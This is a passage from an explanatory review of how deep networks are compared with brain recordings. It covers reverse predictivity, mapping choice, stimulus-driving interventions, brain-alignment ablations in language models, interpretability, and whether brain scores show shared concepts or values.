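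*Reverse Predictivity* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025) used neurons in macaque IT to predict the units of networks. The stimuli were 1,320 images of ten kinds of object and 300 altered versions, such as outlines and drawings, according to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026). The networks explained about half of the variance in IT, but the neurons could not predict many of the networks' units. Between monkeys, prediction worked equally well in both directions. The units that IT could predict were also better at predicting human behaviour, so the remaining units seem to reflect something other than what people and monkeys do.

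Part of the asymmetry could come from the recordings. Researchers can read every unit in a layer but only a small sample of IT neurons, and the features missing from the sample may exist elsewhere in IT. The comparison between monkeys is a good partial control, because a small sample from one monkey was enough to predict the other's recorded neurons. It would be less convincing if the electrodes in both animals reached similar parts of IT and missed the same features.

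Reverse scores can also rise when a network's activity becomes less varied. Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026), in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, trained versions of one network without brain data, using a penalty that controlled how quickly the variance falls from the first principal component to later ones. In the group with the steepest fall, IT explained 29% of the variance in the network's units, up from 12% without the penalty.

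At the same time, the network's effective dimensionality and its ability to predict IT both fell. The harmonic mean of the forward and reverse scores rose from about 20% to 31%, which implies that the network explained only about 33% of the variance in IT at the end. The change may have made the network more like IT, or removed features that the recorded neurons could not predict. A high reverse score is therefore most useful alongside a high forward score and a comparison with other models of similar dimensionality.

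### The mapping that aligns two animals

Thobani and colleagues put Cao and Yamins's idea of transform similarity into practice by using brains to choose the mapping as well as the standard. Their inter-animal transform class is the strictest set of functions that can map one subject's responses to another's as accurately as possible. A set is stricter than any larger set that contains it, so one-to-one matching is stricter than linear regression. The same kind of mapping must then predict responses in both directions between the model and brains.

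They first looked for this mapping in simulated animals, copies of an AlexNet-based model of mouse vision that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training images. Linear regression was good at mapping one copy to another before each layer's activation function, the nonlinear step that turns a unit's summed input into its output, but much worse after it, especially in the middle layers. The match recovered at the next layer's summed inputs, then worsened again after that layer's activation function.

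The activation function in these networks was softplus, $\varphi(z) = \log(1 + e^z)$, which keeps outputs above zero. Suppose a unit in one copy receives the difference between the inputs to two units in another copy. If those inputs are 1 and 3, the difference is −2. The two units' outputs are 1.31 and 3.05, so subtracting the outputs gives −1.74, but the unit's real output is $\varphi(-2) = 0.13$. Thobani and colleagues solved this by undoing the activation function, fitting a linear mapping $W$, and applying the function again:

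$$\hat{y}_B = \varphi\!\left(W \varphi^{-1}(y_A)\right)$$

This mapping predicted the other copies much better than ordinary regression did. A seven-layer network trained on a million responses did little better, which suggests that the simpler mapping had already captured most of what the copies shared. An approximate version also improved predictions between real mice, using recordings from 31 animals in six brain areas. In human fMRI data it offered no advantage over linear regression, perhaps because each voxel averages over too many neurons to show the effect.

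*Contravariance Theory* uses the same effect to argue that if two minimal networks match linearly, their units match too. An activation function works on each unit separately, so two layers that mix the same features differently will usually no longer match linearly once it is applied. But soft matching predicted poorly between Thobani and colleagues' simulated animals, even though they had the same design and training. Real networks of this kind seem to fall short of the theory's ideal case.

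### Why the strictest mapping is not the best

A good mapping should find that V1 in one animal resembles V1 in another more than it resembles V4. Thobani and colleagues call this specificity and measure it with a silhouette score:

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

Here $a$ is an area's average dissimilarity to the same area in other subjects, and $b$ is its average dissimilarity to different areas. The values in this table are invented.

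| Mapping | Same area, other subjects ($a$) | Different areas ($b$) | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very strict | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.25 |
| Intermediate | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.71 |
| Very flexible | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.50 |

A very strict mapping makes even the same area in two animals look different, while a very flexible one makes different areas look alike. Soft matching is stricter than linear regression but had lower specificity in the simulated animals, the mice and the human data. In the simulation, the more flexible seven-layer network made layers harder to tell apart. Its specificity was lower than that of the mapping that accounted for the activation function, but slightly higher than that of linear regression.

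However, a mapping can distinguish brain areas such as V1 and V4 and still confuse networks with different mechanisms, such as a convolutional network and a transformer. *Measuring the Measures* found that stricter mappings were better at grouping networks from the same family. The simulated animals also differed only because of their random seeds, and those differences may not resemble the ones between real individuals. Thobani and colleagues compared only a few mappings, so a better one may exist.

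### Evidence for topographic networks

In the visual cortex, neurons with similar responses tend to lie near one another. Topographic networks reproduce this by arranging their units on a simulated sheet and adding a training objective that favours similar responses in neighbouring units. In earlier work, a topographic network with a moderate weight on this objective best reproduced the layout of the visual cortex. But ordinary regression from model to brain hardly distinguished this network from networks without the objective. One-to-one matching did distinguish them, although all the scores were low.

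Thobani and colleagues repeated the comparison on human fMRI data, using linear regression in both directions. The models still predicted brain responses about equally well, but brain responses predicted some models much better than others. Topographic networks with a moderate spatial objective did best in this second direction. Two-way regression separated the models much more clearly than soft matching did.

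For human data, the improvement came from adding the reverse direction, since the mapping was the usual linear one. The result fits independent evidence about cortical layout, but it could have a simpler cause. Making neighbouring units respond alike may reduce a network's dimensionality, and Kostousov and colleagues' work suggests that lower dimensionality alone can raise the reverse score. However, moderate rather than very strong spatial objectives succeeded, which is some evidence against this explanation. Comparing topographic and ordinary networks of equal dimensionality would test it directly.

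### How a region relates to other regions

Even a two-way comparison usually considers one brain region at a time. Höfling and colleagues added a test of how each region relates to the rest, to separate models that the usual scores left tied. They repeatedly drew ten people at random from their ten subjects, with repeats allowed, and calculated the best model's average score for each draw. A model tied with the best one if its own average fell within the middle 95% of these values. The tied models included ones with different designs and training.

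The researchers then used one person's activity in a region, such as V1, to predict or match another person's activity in each of the 19 regions. The resulting list of scores is that region's alignment pattern. They made the same kind of list for a model layer and correlated the two lists. In this invented example, both models score 0.9 for V1.

| Predictor | V1 | V2 | V4 | MT | Correlation with the brain's pattern |
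|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 in another person | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | |
| Model A | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.00 |
| Model B | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.26 |

Model B may be useful for predicting V1, but it is a poor model of V1 because it matches higher areas almost as well. Visual features become more complex along the pathway, so V1 itself should not match higher areas that closely.

The brain's patterns were consistent across people and different for each region. Each pattern comes from comparing different people, so one person's head movements or changes in alertness cannot produce it. For six of the regions, the pattern also resembled anatomical connections more closely than chance would predict. Those connections had been traced with diffusion MRI in 1,065 other people.

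No model reproduced the patterns as well as another brain did, and the models with the best ordinary scores often did not reproduce them best. V-JEPA models led the ordinary ranking, but they no longer qualified for most regions when Höfling and colleagues required models to do well on both measures. None of the language models tested passed a related test in Jia's framework.

The patterns have the same weaknesses as the scores used to build them. Höfling and colleagues relied mainly on RSA, and in V1 the best model's raw RSA score was only 0.22. They caution that there are many ways to match a brain poorly, so differences between low scores may mean little even after normalisation. They also suggest comparing models with the average of the other nine people, a higher and less noisy standard than a single person.

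Correlating the patterns ignores how much the scores vary between regions. A model with scores of 0.898, 0.888, 0.873 and 0.863 in the example would match V1's pattern almost perfectly, although its scores hardly differ between regions. A high pattern score should therefore come with a check that the model's differences between regions are about as large as the brain's.

### Which differences each comparison can detect

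The comparisons detect different kinds of mismatch. In the table, the NeuroAI Turing Test uses linear regression unless stated otherwise, and inter-animal transforms use two-way mapping.

| Difference between model and brain | NeuroAI Turing Test | Inter-animal transforms | Alignment patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model has many features that the brain lacks | Missed, though RSA may detect it | Detected when the brain predicts the model | Detected only if it changes the pattern |
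| The same features are mixed differently across units | Missed, though soft matching may detect it | Missed if the mapping is linear | Missed |
| The activation function is different | Mostly missed | Possibly detected with single-neuron recordings | Mostly missed |
| One layer combines features of several brain regions | Missed | Possibly detected when the brain predicts the model | Detected |
| The model follows texture and the brain follows shape, but the two go together in the images | Slightly lower score | Slightly lower score in both directions | Missed |

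The last row covers the confound between shape and texture, which also affects ordinary scores. If shape and texture correlate at 0.9, a texture-based model and a shape-based brain predict each other at 0.9. Another shape-based brain would predict the first brain at 1.0, so the model would reach 90% of the between-subject consistency in both directions. If the model's match to other regions also depends only on the link between texture and shape, every score in its alignment pattern is 0.9 times the brain's, and the two patterns correlate perfectly.

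Two-way mapping and alignment patterns can therefore rule out models that do well on ordinary scores, but researchers still need images that separate the competing explanations. Feather and colleagues accept controlled experiments with such images as part of their test, with consistency between subjects as the baseline. They find that this baseline is missing from the background-swapping experiment.

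## What do interventions add to prediction?

Stricter scores still compare network and brain responses to the same stimuli, so they can't expose a confound present in all of those stimuli, but an intervention might. Researchers have used networks to pick stimuli that should raise or lower brain activity, and they have altered networks to test whether the part that matches the brain contributes to the network's performance.

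### Why an intervention can count for more

In the earlier example, the neuron responds only to shape, the network represents only texture, and the two properties have a correlation of 0.9 in photographs. A researcher could use the network to find images that should excite the neuron by searching existing photographs for those with a texture value three standard deviations above the mean. If the relation is linear, their shape value will on average be 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 standard deviations above the mean. The neuron will respond strongly, so the network will pass the test even though it represents texture rather than shape.

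The other way is to have a computer change the pixels of an image until the texture value reaches three. The shape value doesn't rise with it, so the neuron barely responds and the network's prediction fails. Synthetic stimuli are therefore a harder test than selected ones, because they can separate properties that occur together in nature.

Even a hard test of this kind shows only that two systems depend on their input in the same way. To find out how they work, someone has to interfere with their parts. The digital clock described earlier perfectly predicts the angle of the mechanical clock's minute wheel, so a person could get the wheel to any angle by waiting until the digital clock showed the matching time, even though the two clocks work differently.

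### Images that drive neurons in V4

Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo published the best-known test with synthetic images in *Science* in 2019. According to MIT News' *Putting vision models to the test*, they started with a network trained to recognise objects in more than a million images. They showed images to monkeys and to the network, and used the responses to match groups of 5 to 40 recorded neurons in area V4 with units in the network. An algorithm then generated new images that the network predicted would put chosen neurons into a chosen state.

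In the first condition, called stretching, the team tried to push a neuron far beyond its usual activity. The resulting images did not resemble natural objects, but the target neurons were on average about 40% more active than with natural images. In the second, the team tried to excite one neuron while keeping its neighbours quiet. This is harder, because an image that excites one V4 neuron usually excites others. The team managed it for most of the neurons tested, with little increase in the activity of the surrounding ones.

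A network that predicted V4 only through a confound in photographs would probably have failed this test. The result is therefore better evidence than a predictivity score would be that the network's features are close to those V4 neurons respond to. But the network's predictions were only about 54% accurate for the synthetic images, compared with nearly 90% for natural ones. Some of that drop is expected because the team fitted the mapping to natural images and did not update it. The rest suggests that the network and V4 differ in ways that tests on natural images did not reveal.

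The team also used only one network. If a network with a very different design could produce images that work equally well, the success would be weak evidence about the first network's design. DiCarlo presented the result mainly as a useful application, one that works whether or not anyone understands the model.

### Sentences that drive the language network

In *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024) tried the same idea with language. Five people read 1,000 varied six-word sentences in an fMRI scanner. The researchers averaged the response to each sentence across the left hemisphere's language areas and the five people, then fitted a ridge regression to predict that average from the activations in layer 22 of GPT-2 XL. For held-out sentences, the predicted and measured responses had a correlation of 0.38, against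 a noise ceiling of 0.56.

They then ran the model on about 1.8 million sentences from nine collections of text and kept the 250 with the highest predicted responses ("drive" sentences) and the 250 with the lowest ("suppress" sentences). The drive sentences included "Turin loves me not, nor will," and a typical suppress sentence was "We were sitting on the couch." New participants read both kinds along with the original sentences. The percentages in the table are relative to the response to the original sentences.

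| Sentences and scanning design | Participants | Drive | Suppress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected, all kinds mixed together | 3 | 85.7% higher | 97.5% lower |
| Selected, each kind in its own block | 4 | 12.9% higher | 56.6% lower |
| Altered by the computer, mixed | 2 | 57% higher | No suppression |

The effect went in the same direction in new people and under two designs, though its size varied a great deal. In the mixed design, predicted and observed responses correlated at 0.43 across all 1,500 sentences and at 0.30 across the 1,000 ordinary sentences alone.

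The sentences in the first two rows came from existing text, so the confound problem applies to them. The third row is closer to Bashivan and colleagues' method because the computer started from a random sentence and changed it step by step to raise or lower the predicted response. Suppression failed in this case, which Tuckute and colleagues think is because the altered sentences often looked like lists of words, which the regression had never been fitted on. If so, the model's predictions of low responses depended on properties that occur together in real sentences.

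The model also had to predict only how strongly the language network as a whole responds, which is much simpler than predicting a pattern of activity. The researchers collected ratings of the sentences and found that the response depended mainly on surprisal and how well formed the sentence was. A program that computed just those two might have picked sentences that worked nearly as well. *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* supports this, at least for part of the network. In eight people who listened to 200 sentences, surprisal alone explained the responses of the frontal language regions relatively well, without any features from the language model.

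The experiment is not evidence for GPT-2's design in particular, either. A regression from BERT-large, a bidirectional model, also predicted brain responses to held-out sentences well, although the team did not use it to choose sentences.

### Putting brain activity into a network

Control through stimuli does not show whether the activity a network and a brain share matters for the task. A predictivity score counts all shared variance equally, including variance that neither system uses for recognition. Sexton and Love (2022), in *Reassessing hierarchical correspondences between brain and deep networks through direct interface*, proposed a test that counts only the shared activity that is useful for the task. If a layer corresponds to a brain area, the network should still reach the right answer when activity from that area replaces the layer's own.

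A network can be split at any layer $q$. Call the layers up to that point $g_q$ and the remaining ones $h_q$. Normally the network turns an image $x$ into a set of probabilities for the possible labels:

$$p = h_q(g_q(x))$$

Sexton and Love removed the first half and supplied the brain's response $b$ to the same image instead:

$$p = h_q(W b)$$

The matrix $W$, fitted on other images, translates brain activity into the layer's activity. If a person looked at a car in the scanner, the second half of the network should output "car" from the translated activity, without receiving an image.

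They did this with VGG-16, a convolutional network, using two sets of human fMRI recordings and one set of recordings from V4 and IT in two macaques. In all three, every brain area worked best when its activity entered at a late layer. This was true even of V1. But when they analysed the monkey recordings with Brain-Score's regression method, earlier areas matched earlier layers, which is the familiar pattern.

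The network's learned features must have helped identify the objects, because standard classifiers applied directly to the fMRI data did no better than chance. The method even worked for categories left out when the translation was fitted. For example, the network could still recognise a horse using a translation fitted without any horses.

To explain the late match, Sexton and Love propose that IT sends information about the object back to earlier areas. Most of V4's activity would still follow simple properties of the image, which is why regression matches it to a middle layer, but the part that helps with recognition would come from IT. They tested the timing in the monkey recordings in 10-millisecond steps. In overall firing, V4 first predicted IT's later activity, but in the activity that could drive the network's answer, IT first predicted V4. This fits the proposal, but it is a statistical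 prediction, not an intervention, so a third area that reached IT before V4 could produce the same order.

A simpler explanation is that the recordings were too poor to drive an early layer. An early layer has many units that hold fine detail, and a limited number of noisy voxels may not be enough to reconstruct it. A late layer needs much less information. Sexton and Love answer that later layers of VGG-16 tend to remove noise added at an earlier one. They also replaced the brain data with the pixels of the images, compressed to 1,200 numbers. The earliest layers then did best, so the method is not inherently biased toward late ones.

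These checks help, but the pixel data had none of the noise of an fMRI scan. Sexton and Love also rightly argue that poor data cannot support a claim that an area matches an early layer, but such data cannot refute the claim either. The safer conclusion is that V1 recordings contain some information about object category that a late layer can use. This is a much weaker claim than saying that V1 does what a late layer does.

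### Training a language model away from the brain

In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) tried to remove whatever lets a language model predict the brain, then tested what else the model had lost.

The experiments used small versions of BERT, GPT-2 and Llama, and two sets of fMRI recordings, one of eight people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter* and one of six people reading stories from *The Moth Radio Hour*. During further training, an added output learned to predict the scans from the model's activity. The training signal from this output was reversed before it reached the model, so the model changed in ways that made the scans harder to predict. The model also continued training on its usual task of predicting words in the stories.

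The matched control went through the same procedure with the scans in shuffled order, so there was no real link between the words and the brain activity to remove. Merlin and Toneva compared the two models only where the procedure had worked, meaning that brain prediction fell significantly while word prediction did not differ significantly. For BERT and *Harry Potter*, six of the eight participants met this condition. The researchers then gave both models more than 200 tests of grammar, meaning, reasoning and other aspects of language.

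| Model | *Harry Potter* scans | *Moth Radio Hour* scans |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | Control significantly better | Control significantly better |
| GPT-2 | Control better, not quite significant (p = 0.055) | No consistent difference |
| Llama | Control significantly better | Control significantly better |

In the case with no consistent difference, the training had also been less successful at removing the model's ability to predict brain activity. Merlin and Toneva conclude that brain alignment is necessary for a language model to keep its linguistic competence.

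The results support a weaker conclusion, because the training could also have removed other information. Feghhi and colleagues found that word meaning, sentence length and word position all help to predict fMRI responses to text. Training a model to make the scans hard to predict should therefore damage this kind of information, and several of the tests depend on it, including those for parts of speech, tense and sentence length. The model would then do worse because it had lost ordinary information about words, which any system needs, rather than something specific to brains.

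The control does not rule this out. Shuffled scans don't correspond to the text, so reversed training on them probably removed less information of any kind. Shuffling also destroys the slow drift of the fMRI signal. In the unshuffled scans, that drift could have caused the other model to lose information about topic or place in the story. A better control would remove the model's ability to predict some other signal that depends on the text, such as the activity of the translation system that Antonello and Huth used, and match the amount of information removed. If that did as much harm, the effect would not be specific to the brain.

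Each test trains a small classifier to read a property from the model's activity, so it shows whether the information is there, not whether the model uses it. The altered models still predicted words in the stories about as well, so the lost information seems to have been unnecessary, at least for that task.

Merlin and Toneva also trained models to predict the scans better. These models beat the shuffled controls in all six settings and beat the original models significantly in four. That is encouraging, but the original models had not been trained further on the stories, so part of the gain over them may come from the extra training on the text.

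The experiment still suggests that the information the models share with the brain is useful information about language, because removing it made the models do worse on the tests. If the match with the brain had rested on some useless quirk of the models, removing that quirk should not have hurt their performance. The experiment doesn't show that the models and the brain process the shared information by the same steps.

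### Control without an explanation

Grujičić and Illari, in *Using deep neural networks and similarity metrics to predict and control brain responses*, conclude that the two vision experiments advance prediction and control but do not yet explain how the brain recognises objects. Their standard for an explanation comes from the philosophers William Bechtel and Robert Richardson. To discover a mechanism, scientists divide a system into parts, divide what it does into operations, and work out which part carries out which operation. Many divisions of the brain fit the evidence, so researchers can be fairly confident in the parts and operations only when they can match one to the other.

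By this standard, each experiment covers about half the path from image to behaviour. Bashivan and colleagues worked from the image to V4 but did not trace how the extra activity affected later areas or the monkey's behaviour. They also pushed neurons beyond their normal range, so their results may not show how V4 works in ordinary vision. Sexton and Love worked from a layer to an answer, but that answer was the network's label, not the behaviour of a person or monkey.

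The two experiments also disagree about which part of a network corresponds to V4. Bashivan and colleagues controlled V4 neurons through the part of the network that stands for V4, following the usual order of layers and areas, but Sexton and Love matched V4 to the late layers. Grujičić and Illari write that inconsistent models are acceptable for some purposes, but not for finding the actual mechanism of object recognition.

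The conflict may be less stark than they suggest. If Sexton and Love are right about feedback, V4 carries mostly middle-level features and a smaller signal about the object, and each experiment detected one of the two. But then no single layer corresponds to V4, and a researcher who used only one of the two methods would never notice. Grujičić and Illari recommend deciding in advance which layer represents which brain area and building the network around that hypothesis, so that a mismatch would be evidence against it.

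### Opening up the network

People can use a network to control neurons without understanding how the network works. Computer scientist Ellie Pavlick told The Brown Daily Herald, in *AI foundation models may revolutionize neuroscience, Brown researchers say*, that a theory of how an AI system works would be a candidate theory of what happens in people. She and Thomas Serre argue in *From Prediction to Understanding* that researchers should therefore first find out how the network works, then test whether the brain works the same way.

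A study of simulated orbits illustrates why prediction cannot replace intervention. Researchers trained networks on orbits that obeyed Newton's laws. The networks predicted the orbits very accurately but failed on related physics problems, so they had apparently not learned the laws, although the laws were simple and had produced all the data.

The tools for looking inside come from mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to find the algorithm that a network has learned and the units that carry it out. Serre and Pavlick describe small circuits in language models that continue a repeated sequence or suppress irrelevant input. Researchers can also steer a model by adding a fixed list of numbers, $d$, to its activity. Given the word "good", one such list leads the model to produce "bad" and another leads it to "bueno". Roughly,

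$$v_{\text{bad}} \approx v_{\text{good}} + d_{\text{opposite}}$$

where $v$ is the activity for each word, and the same $d$ works for other words. Serre and Pavlick turn this into a prediction about people: if the brain organises concepts in a similar way, simple addition on patterns of brain activity should also recover such relations. A researcher could estimate $d$ from the responses to pairs such as "hot" and "cold" and check whether it leads from the response to "good" towards the response to "bad".

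This hypothesis is more specific than a claim of general similarity, and it could fail. Even if it succeeded, the evidence from the brain would still be correlational. Researchers can show that the model uses $d$ by adding it and observing that the output changes, but in a person they would only be looking for the pattern in recordings.

*Explaining Brain Computation Through Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* sets out a similar programme with two routes. Researchers can start from a mechanism found in a network and look for it in the brain, or start from an existing match between a network and a brain area and use interpretability to find the components responsible for it. In the second route, predictivity scores would have the smaller but useful role of helping researchers decide where to look.

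Cowley, Stan and colleagues (2026) have taken this approach furthest. In *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex*, they built a network that predicts the responses of V4 neurons in macaques, alternating between recording new data and retraining the model. The network had 60 million parameters, far too many to understand. They then compressed it into models with about 12,000 parameters that predicted about as well.

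The compact models were small enough for the researchers to examine how they work. The models have similar filters in their early stages, but each combines the filters' outputs differently to become selective for a particular feature. Cowley and colleagues worked out how this combining step makes one model neuron selective for dots, which gave them a hypothesis about the circuit behind real dot-selective neurons in V4. Experimenters can test that hypothesis in the cortex, and it could be wrong even though the model predicts well.

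If a compressed model with 12,000 parameters predicts a neuron about as well as one with 60 million, the larger model's score is no reason to believe that the brain needs anything like that model's machinery. The result also doesn't show that networks trained to recognise objects learn the same circuits, because the team fitted its models to V4 responses.

Interpretability also has an identifiability problem. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) says the search for circuits rests on the assumptions that a simpler algorithm can explain the network's behaviour and that a small subset of the network carries out that algorithm. Neither assumption has to hold for a given network, let alone for a brain. Sun and Toneva (2026) write in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* that the field has no precise definition of a valid interpretation.

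One proposal is to test whether two models share an interpretation without first writing that interpretation down. It treats two interpretations as equivalent if all their possible implementations are equivalent. An algorithm for estimating this has been tested on transformers. The conditions for equivalence rely on how similar the models' representations are, so the choice of similarity measure matters here too. Extending the method to brains would be much harder, because researchers can record and change only a small sample of neurons.

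## What do the scores support about shared concepts and shared values?

Besides a network's mechanism, people hope to learn from brain scores whether the network understands the world as people do and whether it will act well. Merlin and Toneva note that some researchers expect language models that match the brain to be safer and more trustworthy. The reasoning is that a high score shows that a model has human concepts, such as harm and fairness, and that a model with those concepts also has human values. Either step could fail, because a model might predict brain activity without having the concept of harm, or have the concept without any tendency to avoid causing harm.

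### Similar maps and similar meanings

The philosopher Paul Churchland proposed a theory in which a match in activity could amount to a match in meaning. In his state-space semantics, a network's possible patterns of activity form a space, each concept occupies a region of it, and concepts that lie close together have similar meanings. A space for faces might have dimensions for nose width and other features, so that similar faces lie close together. The theory fits psychological findings that people largely agree about which things are similar and identify a word faster after a related one. If Churchland is right, RSA compares meanings, because it compares the distances between patterns of activity.

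Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in 1992 that closeness makes sense only within a single space. To compare two people's concepts of a dog, a researcher would have to know that their spaces have the same dimensions and that those dimensions mean the same thing, but the theory was supposed to avoid the problem of sameness of meaning.

Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, replied that the dimensions need not match as long as the distances do. They trained small networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Separate groups of networks received the samples in different forms:

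- the intensity of the light at 12 wavelengths, as 12 numbers
- the same intensities as 96 binary digits
- the same intensities, each spread over five units
- only the sample's number in a list sorted by colour

They then compared the networks' internal activity with an early form of RSA. Networks given the same form of input correlated above 0.87, and networks given different forms of the light data correlated above 0.8. The networks that received list numbers matched the others somewhat less closely.

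The experiment shows that systems with different inputs can develop similar maps. But the networks that received list numbers had no information about light, and could not have classified a colour sample that wasn't on the list. They still resembled the networks that responded to light, probably because all the networks had to give the same five labels. Learning those labels moves samples of the same colour closer together in a network's map and samples of different colours further apart. Two systems can therefore have similar maps without responding to the same thing in the world.

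Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, answered that the measure compares the wrong kind of space. The dimensions of a network's activity are its units, whereas the dimensions of a concept are the properties a person associates with it. In their example, two people agree about the hardness, colour and weight of rocks, but one also believes that rocks are more alive than turtles. It is doubtful that the two have similar concepts of a rock.

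Distances can hide a difference of this kind. Suppose that a person and a model both place objects by their hardness $h$, their weight $w$ and how alive they are, $a$. The squared distance between two objects is

$$d^2 = \Delta h^2 + \Delta w^2 + \Delta a^2$$

The person gives rocks, bricks and pillows an $a$ of 0, and the model gives them all an $a$ of 1. Within each system, $\Delta a$ is zero for every pair, so RSA gives a perfect match even though the model treats rocks as living things. Regression does not detect the difference either, because a feature with the same value for every stimulus cannot affect how well the predictions correlate with the responses. Adding a dog, which both systems treat as alive, would reveal the difference.

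Laakso and Cottrell's answer therefore gets stronger as the stimuli become more varied. Fodor and Lepore's standard may also be too strict for practical purposes. They ask whether two people can have similar concepts of Nebraska if only one has heard of Guadalajara and has a view about how far away it is. Most people would say yes, since no two people share all their beliefs. A partial match can be informative if researchers know which differences matter for their claim.

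### What people do with concepts

People use concepts to refer to things, classify new cases and reason. A map of similarities can be accurate without showing whether a network uses concepts in any of these ways.

Even within neuroscience, it is hard to establish what neural activity refers to. *Decoding cognitive neuroscience* discusses an argument by the philosopher Frances Egan about neurons that respond to faces, but also to face-like shapes and to two dots above a curved line. Egan argues that a scientist who says these neurons represent faces has chosen the most intuitive description. A model and a brain can agree closely on ordinary photographs even if one responds to faces and the other to dots and curves. Testing both on faces in profile and drawings of dots would reveal the difference, just as objects with the wrong texture reveal whether a system responds to shape or texture.

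A model can also score well without being able to apply a concept as the brain does. *High-level visual representations in the human brain* describes a study in which people viewed natural scenes in a scanner while a language model received only written captions. The model's activity predicted responses across the higher visual areas, with both RSA and regression. The model and those areas evidently share information about what the scenes contain. But the score is not evidence that the model could find a dog in a photograph, because the model was never given any photographs.

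Prediction also does not require anything as rich as a set of concepts. In *Evaluating scientific theories as predictive models in language neuroscience*, researchers wrote 606 yes/no questions about text and had language models answer each one for every ten-word stretch of 20 hours of stories. The answers to 35 of these questions predicted three listeners' fMRI responses with an average correlation of 0.097, which was 13.9% better than a standard, much larger word-embedding model. The correlation is low, so the answers leave most of the response unexplained. Still, they predicted some of it, even though a list of 35 yes/no answers cannot draw a conclusion or recognise a new case.

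Scores from some brain areas are better evidence about concepts than scores from others. *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* (2025) concerns areas that represent the same concept across different forms, such as words and pictures. A high score in these areas is harder to explain by the wording or the look of the pictures alone.

Reasoning is the most demanding use, and it often depends on small differences. Fodor and Lepore point out that imitation diamonds are made to resemble diamonds, yet people who want one don't want the other. A landscape with a tiger may look much like the same landscape without one. In an RSA with 100 images, only one of the 4,950 distances compares those two directly, so a model that treated them as identical could still score very high.

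Much of a language model's brain-predictivity score comes from word meaning. But moral judgement also depends on who did what to whom, and *Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations* found little match between models and the brain on this.

### Two agents with the same map of harm

Even if a model had exactly the human concept of harm, it might not share human values. A skilled con artist, for example, may understand trust as well as an honest person does and still exploit it.

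Consider two artificial agents that represent how much harm an action would do. The numbers are invented.

| Action | Harm $h$ | Value to the protective agent, $-h$ | Value to the harmful agent, $+h$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry a stranger's bag | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Break a promise | 4 | −4 | 4 |
| Push someone downstairs | 9 | −9 | 9 |

Each agent picks the action with the highest value, so the protective agent carries the bag and the harmful agent pushes someone downstairs. Suppose a brain area responds to each action as $y = 2h$. A regression from the layer that holds $h$ gives a weight of 2 for both agents and predicts the area's response perfectly. The two agents therefore get the same predictivity score, although their preferences are always opposite.

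It might seem that the researcher has just looked at the wrong layer, and that a later layer, which holds the agent's own preferences, would show the difference. But the regression fits a weight of −2 to the protective agent and +2 to the harmful one:

$$-2 \times (-h) = 2 \times (+h) = 2h$$

Both predictions are again perfect. RSA and CKA also give the agents equal scores, because reversing the sign of every value leaves the distances between them unchanged. Weights fitted to one agent would make exactly the wrong predictions for the other, but standard scoring fits new weights to each model. To tell the agents apart, the researcher would have to look at how the values affect their choices.

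The usual brain data make it even harder to infer shared values from the scores, because people in the scanner look at photographs or follow stories rather than decide whether to help or harm anyone. Some stories have moral content, but an overall score does not separate that content from everything else in the text.

### Brain recordings with moral material

A few studies have tested language models on brain recordings of people making moral judgements. In *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models*, Karpov, Cho and colleagues (2024) used fMRI data from people who read short scenarios about harmful, impure or neutral actions, some intentional and some accidental, and rated how wrong each action was. They predicted these recordings from three language models, before and after fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task). They fine-tuned the models on questions about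 right and wrong from the ETHICS benchmark, on the brain recordings, or on both. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and recorded activity.

| Model | No fine-tuning | ETHICS only | ETHICS and fMRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 0.217 | Not reported | 0.213 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.173 | 0.145 | 0.156 |
| DeBERTa-v2-xlarge | 0.271 | 0.266 | 0.273 |

Fine-tuning did not significantly improve the scores. Adding brain data did not make the models better at the ETHICS questions than training on the questions alone. The models also predicted regions linked to moral reasoning no better than visual regions, which were included as a control. The scores may therefore reflect general properties of the text, such as its length or timing, rather than its moral content. Karpov and colleagues call for larger datasets. The models were also small and old even for 2024, so the study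 does not rule out a better result with newer ones.

The preprint *Emergent Moral Representations in Large Language Models* reports a more positive result. It uses moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into a few types, such as care, fairness and loyalty. The researchers could identify these types from the activity of several mid-sized language models, most clearly in the middle layers. Under RSA, those layers best matched the posterior cingulate cortex, a region towards the back of the brain's inner surface. The same layers also predicted how wrong people judged actions to be. The researchers conclude that models and people have "a shared computational substrate for moral evaluation."

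The choice of region is plausible, since the posterior cingulate was among the regions that distinguished moral from non-moral judgements in a separate fMRI study described by UC Santa Barbara. But the conclusion goes further than the evidence. RSA and the prediction of wrongness ratings show that the models' activity contains information related to people's moral judgements. They don't show that a model evaluates actions by the same steps as people, and the two agents above would both pass these tests.

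The match might also come from the subject matter of moral texts. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) tested this possibility inside 14 language models, without brain data. The researchers wrote moral sentences and matched sentences about other norms, then changed one word in each, such as "with" to "without". The neurons that seemed specifically moral followed the subject matter of the moral sentences more than the moral standard. In the models' behaviour, however, the word change had a larger effect on the moral sentence than on its match in 11 of 28 comparisons, and a smaller effect in none. Internal activity that looks moral may therefore be a poor guide to the moral distinctions a model makes in its answers.

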